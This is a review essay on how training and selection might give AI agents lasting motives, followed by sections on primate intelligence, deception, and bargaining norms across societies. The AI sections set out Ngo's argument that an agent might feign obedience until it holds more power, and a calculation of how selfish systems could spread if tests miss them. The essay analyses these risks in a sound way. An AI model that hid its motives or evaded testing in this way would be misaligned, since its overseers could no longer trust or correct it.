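In the main step of the proof, a rare mutant that does y among residents that do x meets its own type with probability σ and a resident otherwise. Its average payoff is (1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y). Residents with κ = σ already choose the action that maximises this expression, so no mutant can earn more by acting differently.

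In the helping game, an agent with this preference compares the following values:

| Partner's action | Value of helping | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 2 | 3(1 − κ) |
| Refuses | 3κ − 1 | 0 |

In both rows, helping is better when κ > 1/3. The threshold for assortment in the previous section was also 1/3, but κ describes a motive, which the agent can take into other games. For example, two agents may contest a prize worth half of what an agent loses if it is defeated in a fight. Selfish agents fight half the time. According to Alger and Weibull's formula, agents with κ = 1/3 fight a quarter of the time, and those with κ = 1 never fight.

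This motive differs from altruism, but both can produce the same behaviour in the helping game, where an altruist that gives its partner's payoff a weight above 1/3 also helps. Suppose instead that two foragers each decide whether to keep watch. Watching costs 1, and if at least one of them watches, both gain 3. An altruist that expects its partner to watch stays idle, because a second guard adds no benefit. An agent with κ above 1/3 that must choose between watching and idling still watches, because it gives weight to what would happen if both were idle.

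The result rules out only preferences that lead to different behaviour. In the helping game, an agent with κ = 0.4 behaves just like one with κ = 0.9, or one that merely enjoys handing over food, so selection in that game can't favour any of them over the others. In the contest for a prize, the same two values of κ lead to fights 21 and 3 per cent of the time. A population that faces many kinds of game is therefore more likely to evolve a general motive than one that faces a single game. The model also leaves out some of the complexity of social life, since agents meet in pairs and cannot choose or leave their partners.

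### Rewards that an agent gives itself

Alger and Weibull's agents are born with their preferences. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models how an agent might instead acquire a preference from someone else during its lifetime. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with a few obstacles. It lost 0.045 points of reward for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square, because it still lost points on the way but no longer gained any when it arrived.

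Another agent had an extra network that learned, while the caregiver was present, to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. Its total reward was

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ,

where Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ the network's prediction of it. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. Agents that had trained with one obstacle also used the internal reward to learn to get around five, and did about as well as agents that still received the real reward.

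Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then tested helping in the same way. A second agent was stuck behind a boulder, and the caregiver rewarded the learner only when that agent reached its goal. After the caregiver left, the ordinary learner stopped moving boulders, while the learner with the internal reward kept helping in new layouts.

The internal reward has to be accurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the predicting network on a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often. It had learned to walk in loops that the network wrongly scored as good.

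The agent that kept moving boulders passes part of the test for a value, because it helped without external reward and in unfamiliar layouts. But Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built in both the predicting network and the switch that turns it on when the caregiver leaves. They showed that such a mechanism can make a behaviour outlast its reward, but not that ordinary training would create the mechanism. The agents also kept learning after the caregiver left. If learning had stopped then, the ordinary agent would have kept heading for the green square out of habit. A disposition that persists in an agent that has stopped learning may therefore still disappear with further training.

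### Ngo's argument about entrenched motives

Richard Ngo (2020), in *Multi-agent safety*, argues that training could create lasting motives without anyone intending it. Ngo pictures agents that learn together in a large simulated world, where each agent's progress makes the task harder for the others. Researchers reward them for something simple, such as gathering food, and afterwards train them briefly for real work. The argument has three premises:

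1. In such a world, interaction among the agents selects for skills and motives that the reward never names.
2. Motives that are useful in almost every situation, such as gathering resources and building coalitions, become entrenched.
3. Light training afterwards teaches an agent to hide such a motive more easily than to drop it.

Ngo gives the example of an agent that learned to amass resources in simulation and then trains to be a chief executive, a job in which it should not hoard resources for itself. The agent might lose its old goal, or it might realise that the best way to achieve that goal in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo thinks feigned obedience is more likely because it takes only one more inference, while losing the goal means undoing what training has reinforced for a very long time.

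Ngo asks which goals an agent acquires in the first place. This differs from the better-known *instrumental convergence* argument that an agent with almost any goal has reason to seek power and preserve itself.

There is good evidence that interaction produces behaviour that is not directly rewarded. The programs in the poor orchard learned to shoot although they were rewarded only for apples. There is less evidence that interaction produces new motives. Ngo suggests that competition for food might lead agents to develop theories of physics, new ways of communicating and coalitions, but an agent could have all of these and still use them only to get food. It would need some reason to start wanting resources or allies for their own sake. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that people come to want such things because nobody can plan a whole lifetime in detail, so it is efficient to want what earlier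 generations found useful. The same might be true of a neural network that plans poorly, but a better planner would need this shortcut less.

The training setting also matters, and language models acquired most of their general skills from text rather than from competing for simulated food. Ngo considered GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the closest existing system to this pattern of long general training followed by brief specialisation, but was not sure it was useful to describe the model as having motivations.

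Long reinforcement does not by itself make a motive last. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's ordinary learner stopped going to the green square soon after the caregiver left, despite thousands of rewarded episodes. But in Brown and Young's mazes, features of the first goal still attracted agents after they had trained on a second. The results probably differ because trips to the green square came to only lose the learner reward, whereas nothing in the mazes penalised the old attraction. If so, motives last when later training doesn't penalise them, and gathering resources would be hard to train away because it remains useful in most tasks. However, both experiments used small networks and goals much narrower than gathering resources.

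The claim that hiding a motive is easier than dropping it is the weakest of the three. Hiding it takes only one more inference if the agent already knows that it is in training, expects more freedom later and cares what happens then. An agent that lacks any of these has much more to learn. Ngo doesn't consider that it might also go on hoarding in simulated worlds but not in an office, with no plan to resume later.

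Ngo is still right that training which scores only behaviour cannot favour an obedient executive over one that feigns obedience, because the two behave alike until the second has enough power to disobey. This is partly why Ngo would train agents to obey people early on, during the long simulated phase.

### Four routes to spite

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes four ways training might give an agent a wish to frustrate others. One is the commitment effect from the raiding example, where others give way to an agent because they know it will accept losses to harm them. Games like Chicken, where one player's aggression makes the other back down, could encourage such a wish.

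Spite can also be a direct proxy for reward. If only the highest scorer in a group survives selection, an agent can improve its chances by lowering the others' scores, and it may come to want this for its own sake. An agent that imitates people may learn spite from those who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.

The last route is faulty generalisation. Suppose two agents cooperate because each would punish a single offence for ever. As long as the threat works, neither carries it out, so training never corrects its harshness. The agents may then be extremely vengeful towards a partner that makes mistakes.

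The commitment route works only if others recognise the motive often enough, which in the raiding example means more than a third of the time. Relative scoring doesn't require recognition, because in small groups it rewards harm whatever others believe about the attacker. But under relative scoring, an agent that only wants a high rank behaves the same way as one that enjoys other agents' losses. To distinguish them, an experimenter could switch to absolute scores, make sure that the agents have noticed, and see which of them still harm others when doing so lowers their own score.

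Macé and colleagues note that people rarely have a general wish to harm others, while the wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is ubiquitous. People also often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. A motive that first spread because it deterred attacks could well produce such acts once it no longer depended on that advantage.

Whether early spite survives until the end of training depends on how much the order of training matters, which Macé and colleagues call *path-dependence*. If path-dependence is high, an agent first acquires various motives that happen to earn reward, and some of them later develop into a coherent goal. By then the agent may understand its training well enough to comply with it to protect that goal. If path-dependence is low, the result depends only on the training objective and the kinds of solution the network learns most easily.

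If two agents finish training under the same objective, but one began with zero-sum games and the other with cooperative ones, the first could remain more spiteful when path-dependence is high. They should end up alike when it is low. Ngo's argument requires high path-dependence. Macé and colleagues leave open which case is closer to the truth. With the answer, designers would know whether to worry more about the early games or the final objective.

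### Natural selection or breeding

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects selfishness to arise from competition between whole AI systems. Boudry and Friederich set out this argument and dispute it in *The Selfish Machine?*. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some leave more copies than others, and that copies resemble their originals. On his account, AI systems meet these conditions because many different ones compete and developers copy the features of those that succeed. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, except towards relatives and partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks thinks that AIs far more capable than people would have little reason to treat us well, because we would hardly be related to them and could do little for them in return.

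Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions, but breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and that developers still decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could select systems for lethality, much as people have bred fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral" by copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

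Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. But they find the comparison with dogs too reassuring. They argue that breeders select for traits such as coat colour, which do not affect their control over the animal, whereas developers select for intelligence, which does. They add that openly available models have no single breeder, and that users and platforms may favour systems that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry quotes and answers these objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

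Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs much stronger but no harder to control. This comparison is weak. As Boudry and Friederich point out, a chess program has no information about its own situation, so it could not resist control however well it played. Boudry also argues that selection by many breeders with different tastes is still selective breeding. That is true, but a harmful trait can spread whether or not anyone chose it.

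Which side is right depends on how much selfishness helps a system get copied and how often tests expose it. Suppose selfish systems do better at paid work, so that developers are 20 per cent more likely to copy them. Suppose also that tests expose a share d of the selfish systems, and developers discard those. Selfish systems then leave 1.2(1 − d) copies for every copy an unselfish system leaves, so they spread if d is less than 1/6. If selfishness made systems three times as likely to be copied, tests would have to catch more than two-thirds of them to stop the spread. Human control over copying is therefore not enough unless people can also recognise the trait, which is harder in a system that behaves well only during tests than in a dog that bites.

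Boudry and Friederich consider this appeal to deception circular, since a system must already be selfish before it has any reason to hide it. Ngo avoids this circularity by explaining how earlier training might have supplied the motive. If Ngo's premises hold, deception would not require many generations of increasingly selfish systems.

Boudry also discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and the new versions survive largely based on their coding test scores. People chose the tests, so Boudry counts this process as breeding. But a coding score doesn't measure obedience. Unless someone also checks for selfishness, d is zero, and any selfish trait that raised the score would spread.

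### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

Hendrycks's argument concerns populations of systems that developers copy or discard. Within a single training run, gradient learning instead estimates which small changes to a network would increase the reward and makes them, so no competing system has to be discarded. The Hungarian research network HUN-REN notes in its release on Müller and colleagues' paper that evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits, as Wang and colleagues' agents did, and could improve by design instead of relying on chance mutations.

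Evolution has also given animals drives that affect what they learn from others. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri imagines an AI with the equivalent of a human childhood and argues that a capable AI's character depends more on its training than on its underlying machinery. Steven Byrnes objected that most children learn to play with others because they already want to play. A program that only learns chess would still learn only chess if it grew up in a loving family. A social environment that makes a child cooperative may therefore not make a network cooperative if the network lacks the same drives.

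Gradient learning also lacks kinship, which lets genes for helping siblings spread. Self-play might seem to have the same effect more strongly, since the partner is an exact copy, but in a one-off game it usually doesn't. Let a policy help with probability p while its copy helps with probability q. Its expected payoff is

V(p, q) = 3q − p.

Standard self-play treats the partner as part of the environment. It adjusts p according to how V changes when q stays fixed. Each increase in p lowers V by the same amount, so p falls. Both players use the same network, so q falls too. The recipient's gain of 3 never counts in favour of the helper's action.

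Suppose instead that designers keep or discard whole policies according to how well two copies do together. Each copy of a policy that helps with probability p earns V(p, p) = 2p, so the most helpful policy wins. In Alger and Weibull's terms, every new policy meets itself, which gives σ = 1. Standard self-play tests a change in one player while the other stays fixed, which amounts to σ = 0 even though the players are identical. A tournament can put σ between these values. If a new policy plays a share s of its games against its own copy and the rest against established refusers, selection favours helping when s > 1/3, provided that the scores are absolute.

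Standard self-play can still produce cooperation in repeated games, because a partner's later response affects the agent's own reward. Designers can also add the partner's payoff to the agent's own, which in the helping game changes the effect of helping on the agent's reward from −1 to +2. Sharing rewards in this way and selecting agents on their joint results encourage different dispositions. When one guard is enough, an agent that shares its partner's reward learns to stay idle if the partner is going to keep watch. Identical copies selected on their joint results will both keep watch if they can neither randomise nor tell their roles apart, because they must act alike.

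## Comparisons across species: social life, foraging and culture as causes of intelligence

Ngo argues that agents that have to deal with each other become more capable and acquire new motives. Biologists have debated a similar idea about animals for half a century. Some think that monkeys, apes and people became intelligent because their companions were hard to deal with. Others think the cause was the difficulty of finding food, or the advantage of learning from each other. Each account is meant to explain intelligence, but it also suggests what intelligence was for, and therefore how intelligent animals might be inclined to treat each other.

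### Rivals and allies

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) asked why apes can solve difficult reasoning problems in the laboratory when they seem to lead easy lives in the wild. The gorillas that Humphrey watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees poke sticks into termite mounds to catch the insects, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying, without having to reason it out.

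Humphrey argued that the hard problems come from companions. An animal that wants to change another's behaviour must plan, like a chess player, for several possible replies, each of which changes the situation. If animals that plan better leave more offspring, each generation faces cleverer opponents than the last. Humphrey called this a ratchet. Biologists have since simulated it, and AI researchers have tried to exploit it. The ratchet has a limit because socialising takes time from foraging. An animal that socialises all morning must gather food twice as efficiently in the afternoon.

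Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named this idea *Machiavellian intelligence* in 1988. *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) describes success in a group as a balance between cooperation and competition, although the name suggests ruthlessness. Humphrey, too, thought that the main role of intellect was to hold society together, and that sympathy restrains selfishness by leading an animal to adopt some of its partner's goals. Robin Dunbar's *social brain hypothesis* puts more weight on cohesion. In this version, large brains help animals keep a group together so that they can jointly solve ecological problems such as avoiding predators.

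These theories predict that intelligent animals will be good at forming alliances, reading others and misleading them, but not how often an animal will choose to mislead a companion rather than help it.

### Food and causal reasoning

Ecological accounts attribute intelligence to the demands of foraging, such as remembering where and when fruit will be ripe. An animal adapted to these problems might be patient, persistent and willing to explore, but it would have no particular reason to help or deceive others unless they affected its access to food.

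Diet can also affect brain size without requiring intelligence, because brains use a lot of energy. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reports that the human brain accounts for about 20 per cent of an adult's resting energy use and up to about 66 per cent of a child's. A rich diet may simply provide enough energy to support a large brain, so a correlation between fruit-eating and large brains does not show that finding fruit requires intelligence.

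John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed a broader account of human intelligence in 1987, which Steven Pinker developed in 2010. They argue that people occupy a *cognitive niche*, in which they get food by working out cause and effect. A hunter can devise a new trap in an afternoon, while an antelope's defences take many generations to evolve. Language lets the hunter share the design easily, and cooperation makes sharing it worthwhile. If they are right, people should be curious about causes and ready to exchange information. The account is also compatible with deceit. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023) connects human deception with hunting, although a hunter who tricks prey is not necessarily inclined to trick companions.

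### Learning from others

The third group of theories holds that evolution favoured intelligence because it helped animals learn from each other. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues proposed the *cultural intelligence hypothesis* for humans and supported it with tests comparing young children with apes. Carel van Schaik applied a similar idea to apes more generally. An ape that grows up among tolerant, skilled adults has more to learn, so being good at learning is more useful to it.

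Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich's *cultural brain hypothesis* describes the brain as a store of useful knowledge. An animal with a larger brain can hold more knowledge, and it has more to learn from others if its group is larger. Brain size and group size could therefore rise together even if rivalry had no effect on intelligence.

Cultural theories of intelligence predict that animals will pay attention to successful individuals, copy them and tolerate learners. They also give honesty a larger role than Machiavellian theories do, because copying is useful only if the individuals being copied are usually reliable.

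The social and cultural theories overlap. Humphrey compared a primate group to a polytechnic school, where a long childhood gives the young time to learn from their elders. Keeping several generations together leads to quarrels over food and mates, which make social skill important. In this account, culture creates the conditions for rivalry, so a correlation between group size and brain size would fit both theories.

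### How to compare related species

Humphrey recognised that the theory required more socially complex species to be more intelligent, but in 1976 biologists had no agreed measure of social complexity or intelligence. Most later researchers used brain size as a proxy for intelligence, and group size or mating system as a proxy for social complexity. They also had to allow for shared ancestry among the species they compared.

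A sample of ten monkey species with large brains and large groups, and ten lemur species with small brains and small groups, would show a strong correlation between brain size and group size across the twenty species. But the monkeys may all have inherited both traits from one ancestor, in which case the correlation reflects a single evolutionary event. A more informative test would be whether, within each set of relatives, the species with larger groups also evolved larger brains.

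Researchers usually do this with a form of regression:

log(brain) = a + b·log(body) + c·(social measure) + d·(diet measure) + residual.

Unlike an ordinary regression, which treats residuals as independent, a phylogenetic regression treats those of close relatives as correlated. Suppose two lineages separated 10 million years ago on a family tree that goes back 73 million years. They share 63 million years of history, so under the simplest model their residuals should have a correlation of 63/73, or 0.86. Researchers can multiply this correlation by λ, a number between 0 and 1 that they estimate from the data, with 0 meaning that ancestry makes no difference.

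This simple model, called Brownian motion, treats unexplained change as a random walk. Grabowski and colleagues object that it assumes species adapt to a new diet or social system instantly. They instead let brain size y move gradually towards an optimum θ that depends on diet and social life:

dy = −α(y − θ)dt + random change.

The half-life, ln(2)/α, is the time a lineage takes to cover half the remaining distance to its optimum. In one analysis of lemurs and related primates, the optimal brain was 28 per cent smaller for leaf-eaters, and the half-life was 4.4 million years. The brain of a lineage that began eating leaves 4.4 million years ago would so far have shrunk by only about 15 per cent. The effect of diet disappeared under a Brownian motion model, so whether researchers find an effect can depend on the model they choose.

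### What the brain-size comparisons found

Dunbar's 1992 comparison of 38 primate genera found that those with a larger neocortex lived in larger groups. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain and handles much of an animal's perception and reasoning. Dunbar did not use a phylogenetic regression.

Two larger studies in 2017 challenged this result. DeCasien, Williams and Higham analysed 144 species and found that diet predicted brain size but sociality did not. Powell, Isler and Barton analysed 99 species and found that brain size was linked to diet, home range size and whether a species is active by day or night. Their results for group size varied between data sets.

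Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared 83 primates with 85 carnivores. They scored each regression by how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for each extra variable. A lead of more than 6 points counts as strong evidence for the better regression, while a lead of less than 2 doesn't favour either. For primate brains, the best ecological regression beat the best social one by 6.6 points. The best regression overall included group size as well as the variety of foods eaten, gestation length, lifespan and age at weaning.

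That is weaker support for the social brain hypothesis than it may seem. The same regression without group size was less than 2 points behind. The estimated effect was also small. Doubling group size went with a brain about 3 per cent larger for the same body weight. The best regressions for the neocortex, the part of the brain that matters most to Dunbar's hypothesis, contained no social variable. Chambers and colleagues found no support for a social effect in carnivores.

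Grabowski and colleagues found that both diet and social life affected brain size in 128 primate species. Body weight alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in brain size, and diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the rest. Some primates live in groups of several males and females that all have several mates. In others, females live apart and each male's territory overlaps with several of theirs. The model predicts that after 73 million years, relative brain size would be three times as large in a lineage with the first system as in one with the second. Leaf-eating reduced brain size. Species that lived in larger groups had slightly smaller brains, although this seems to be due entirely to lemurs and their relatives.

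| Comparison | Sample | Social effect | Ecological effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, 1992 | 38 primate genera | larger groups, larger neocortex | none found |
| DeCasien and colleagues, 2017 | 144 primates | none found | diet |
| Powell and colleagues, 2017 | 99 primates | inconsistent | diet, home range, activity period |
| Chambers and colleagues | 83 primates | small, whole brain only | diet, home range |
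| Chambers and colleagues | 85 carnivores | none found | home range, for the cerebellum |
| Grabowski and colleagues | 128 primates | mating system | leaf-eating reduces brain size |

Fewer comparisons have tested the cultural account. In a 2017 study of 186 primates, Street, Navarrete and colleagues found that brain size was associated with social learning and lifespan as well as group size. This fits the idea that large brains store knowledge, since an animal that lives longer has more time to acquire and use it. But a large brain also takes a lot of energy to grow, and a long life could help to make up for that, whatever the brain is used for.

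### Why the answers differ

The studies used different species, and the causes of intelligence may differ between them. Grabowski and colleagues found that diet mattered among monkeys and apes, but their best model for lemurs and their relatives did not include it. The mix of species in a sample can therefore change which explanation seems best supported.

The studies also measure social life differently. Some used group size, which has the weaknesses described earlier, while others used mating system. Diet categories are also disputed. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) declined to use DeCasien and colleagues' diet data because they considered the categories inconsistent and found that the data disagreed with other published records.

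Shultz and Dunbar think the conflict arises mainly because researchers mean different things by "a large brain". A chimpanzee's brain is about 5.5 times as large as a tufted capuchin monkey's. If the chimpanzee weighs fifteen times as much, the usual relationship between brain and body size would predict a brain about 4.6 times as large. The chimpanzee's brain is therefore far larger in absolute terms, but only about 20 per cent larger relative to body size.

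Shultz and Dunbar collected 44 earlier studies of primate brains and counted how often each kind of measure gave a significant result. Social measures were associated with the ratio of the neocortex to the rest of the brain in all 6 analyses, but with relative brain size in only 7 of 15. Ecological measures were associated with the neocortex ratio in 1 of 5 analyses, while a leaf-based diet was associated with a small relative brain size in 6 of 7. They conclude that absolute brain size and the neocortex reflect an animal's cognitive ability, while relative brain size reflects how much energy it can spare.

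This may explain part of the disagreement. Performance in cognitive tests tends to rise with absolute brain size, so dividing brain size by body size could remove some of what researchers want to measure. But the tally has weaknesses, because many of the 44 studies used overlapping data and researchers often leave out results that are not significant. The tally also does not explain why the best regressions for the neocortex in Chambers and colleagues' study included diet and home range but no social variable.

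Even a firm correlation would not show whether social life or demanding foraging came first. Shultz and Dunbar argue that social life did, because stable groups appeared when primates became active by day, while tool use and the extraction of hidden food arose later in only a few lineages. But finding fruit can also be demanding, and according to Grabowski and colleagues, the common ancestor of monkeys and apes probably already ate it. They suggest that large brains may have been an adaptation to that diet, and that leaf-eaters later lost some of the brain tissue they no longer needed. They also offer a simpler explanation for leaf-eaters' smaller brains, which is that their large digestive systems leave less energy for the brain.

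### Testing abilities directly

Brain size is an indirect measure of ability, so some researchers give the same tests to many species. The largest comparison of self-control, by Evan MacLean and colleagues in 2014, used two tests and covered 36 species. In the first test, an animal learned to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenters then replaced it with a transparent one, and the animal had to reach around to the end instead of grabbing at the food through the wall. In the second, the animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched someone move it and had to search in the new place.

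Species with larger brains in absolute terms did better on these tests. Among primates, those with more varied diets also did better, but those living in larger groups did not. This favours an ecological explanation, at least for the ability the tests measure.

That ability may be narrow. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and found that common tests often lacked validity and reliability. Some animals with small brains have since performed as well as species with much larger ones. Loyant and colleagues also distinguish stopping an impulsive action from self-control, which they define as giving up something to get a better reward, for example by waiting. MacLean and colleagues' tests required only the first. An animal that had encountered transparent surfaces before might also pass the tube test without having more restraint.

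Only 4 per cent of the tests in the review measured restraint in front of a companion or a person. This kind of restraint matters most to the social brain hypothesis, as when a low-ranking monkey leaves food alone until a dominant one has gone. Testing whether an animal reaches around a tube may reveal little about whether it can restrain itself in this way.

Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, tested three lemur species on a wider set of sixteen tasks, some about objects and others about the behaviour of people, and compared them with chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and macaques. The lemurs did worse with objects but matched the others on the social tasks, although one of the lemur species forages alone and has a brain of 1.6 cubic centimetres, while a chimpanzee's is 368.

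This is a problem for any theory in which social skill requires a large brain. But the comparison left out social learning, because no lemur had copied the experimenter's solution. Also, when the experimenter looked up, the lemurs looked up no more often than they otherwise did. And a task that requires an animal to interpret a person's gestures may not measure how well it can manage rivals of its own species.

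### Deception and the neocortex

Records of deception are more direct evidence of the dispositions that the Machiavellian account predicts. In the 1980s Byrne and Whiten used the term *tactical deception* for behaviour that meets the earlier criteria for functional deception, and asked primatologists for every case they had seen. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* reports more cases in baboons, and especially in chimpanzees, than would be expected from how much each species had been studied. It reports none from lemurs and their relatives.

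*Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004) then compared these records with brain measurements. The sample covered 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. Species with a larger neocortex deceived more often, but group size and the size of the rest of the brain had no significant effect. Byrne's explanation, in the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), was that a successful deceiver has to learn quickly about many individuals, including who is related to whom and how they have treated each other.

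McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, suggested cooperation as a different cause. If animals help only those that help them, one that openly refuses to help gets no help in return, but one that hides its refusals still can. They modelled a population of conditional helpers, open refusers, and deceivers that conceal their refusals.

The earlier helping game, in which two helpers gain 2 each, can illustrate their model. Suppose that helpers always recognise open refusers, and that concealing a refusal lowers a player's payoff by 0.4 and succeeds with probability q. A rare deceiver among helpers then gets 3q − 0.4 on average, which is more than the helpers' 2 if q is above 0.8. Once deceivers have replaced the helpers, nobody is left to deceive. Open refusers then do better than deceivers because they don't lose the 0.4, and both cooperation and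 deception disappear.

Deception lasts if it becomes harder as it becomes more common. Suppose q equals the share x of helpers in a population of helpers and deceivers. Helpers then earn x + x² on average and deceivers earn 3x² − 0.4. These are equal when x is about 0.76, so the population settles at roughly three helpers for every deceiver. If deceivers become more common than that, helpers catch them more often and the deceivers' share falls.

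McNally and Jackson tested the idea on 24 primate species. They gave each species one point for forming coalitions, one for sharing food and one for helping to care for others' young. Species with higher scores had more recorded deception, even after allowing for neocortex size and how much each species had been studied. Once the scores were included, neocortex size no longer had a significant effect. This suggests that opportunities to exploit cooperation matter as well as ability, though 24 species are too few to rule out an effect of neocortex size.

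Both studies rely mostly on anecdotes. Researchers who expect chimpanzees to be cunning may be quicker to recognise a trick in a chimpanzee than in a lemur. Whiten and Byrne (1988) themselves remarked that primates owed their reputation for deceit largely to chimpanzees and the people who had studied them.

*Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* reports a systematic study that used ten cameras to identify which members of a wild band gave alarm calls while people were feeding them. The study found evidence of deceptive calls, most often by adult females. The other monkeys responded to alarms more often when competition for food was high, and there was no direct evidence that they had learned to counter the deception.

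None of these records shows that deceivers value deceit, or even that they understand it. As *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out, an animal can learn how others respond to its behaviour without any idea of what they believe. The consequences of deceit may also discourage it. Whiten and Byrne note that a victim may stop believing a repeated false alarm, and that a deceiver may lose the help of others.

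### Social networks that favour cooperation

Researchers have also found a less direct link between brain size and cooperation. *Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks* (MacLaren, Meng and colleagues, 2024) used records of which primates groomed or touched each other to calculate, for each network, how large the benefit of helping must be relative to its cost for natural selection to favour helping. This threshold equals the number of neighbours in the simple networks described earlier. A more general formula gives it for irregular networks, in which some pairs interact more than others.

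Across 17 species, those with a higher neocortex ratio tended to have lower thresholds. After allowing for the number of partners and how tightly they clustered, MacLaren and colleagues found that an increase of 1 in the ratio was associated with a threshold about 56 per cent lower, though plausible reductions ranged from about 1 to 80 per cent. They could not correct for shared ancestry, which matters because seven of the species were macaques.

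Because they were studying cooperation, they excluded the 13 of their 67 original networks in which their formula predicted that selection would favour harming others at a cost to oneself. The remaining networks therefore cannot show whether species with larger brains are less prone to spite. No one observed whether the animals in these networks helped each other more. The thresholds describe how easily helping could spread in a model in which individuals always help or always refuse and the network never changes.

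### What the same ability can be used for

Chimpanzees and bonobos have the same neocortex ratio in MacLaren and colleagues' data, 3.22, but the threshold for cooperation was 11.4 in the chimpanzee network and 5.0 in the bonobo network. The neocortex ratio therefore cannot explain the difference. Each threshold comes from a single group, so it may not represent the species.

Shultz and Dunbar's data also suggest that cooperation does not always require a large brain. They recorded which of eleven kinds of behaviour each primate species showed and looked for those that tend to occur together. Deception, coalitions, breaking up others' fights, tool use, innovation and social learning formed one cluster, and species that showed more of these had larger brains in absolute terms. Shared care of the young, care by fathers and joint defence of a territory formed a second cluster, and species that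 showed more of these tended to have smaller brains.

We would expect the first cluster if a general ability to learn and solve problems served several purposes. An animal that keeps track of relationships can use that knowledge to choose a reliable ally, calm a quarrel or find a moment to steal unseen. The second cluster suggests that some of the most dependable cooperation in primates comes from traits other than general intelligence, such as a strong inclination to care for the young.

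Differences in temperament may matter even when most abilities are similar. Fichtel and colleagues describe earlier tests of four closely related macaque species that differ in social tolerance. All four did about equally well on tasks with objects, but the more tolerant species did better on one social task and on a test of restraint. Tolerance may have helped them develop those skills, or restraint may have made them more tolerant. Comparing existing species cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would have to change the animals' social conditions and see whether their restraint changed.

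## Human societies: how livelihoods and upbringing shape norms

Human groups make a better comparison than macaque species, which differ in their genes as well as their societies. A baby from any population can grow up with the language and manners of any other, which suggests that people everywhere start with much the same ability to learn. Yet some families grow their own food and rarely need anyone else, while other people hunt whales in crews or sell cattle to strangers. If people from these societies treat a stranger differently in the same situation, the difference is probably learned.

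### Bargaining in small-scale societies

Economists often study norms of fairness with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. University students offer 40 to 45 per cent on average, and they reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time. If players cared only about money, responders would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who knew this would offer as little as possible.

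Students from different countries played the game so similarly that their behaviour seemed to reflect human nature. Then in 1996 Joseph Henrich tried it with the Machiguenga, whose almost self-sufficient families grow food in forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 per cent on average, while students in Los Angeles offered 48 per cent under the same procedure. A team of anthropologists and economists later took the game to fifteen small-scale societies (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005, *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*). The 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages.

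| Society | Livelihood | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | whale hunting in large crews | 58% | not comparable |
| Aché, Paraguay | gardening and foraging, with shared meat | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | herding, with frequent trade | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | gardening by separate families | 37% | 0 of 70 |
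| Hadza, Tanzania | foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | gardening by separate families | 26% | 1 of 21 |

The researchers ranked the societies by how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating with others outside the close family. They also ranked them by market integration, a combined measure of trade, settlement size and political complexity. The best-fitting equation was

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × (cooperation rank) + 0.012 × (market rank).

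The equation predicts an offer of 52 per cent for Lamalera, which has ranks of 7 and 9, and 34 per cent for the Machiguenga, who have ranks of 1 and 4.5. Both predictions differ somewhat from the actual offers, but the two rankings together account for 47 per cent of the variation in offers between societies.

The rankings were subjective, because the field researchers made them by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until everyone was satisfied with the order. Henrich and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether markets and joint work make people fairer, or whether fairer people form more markets and work crews.

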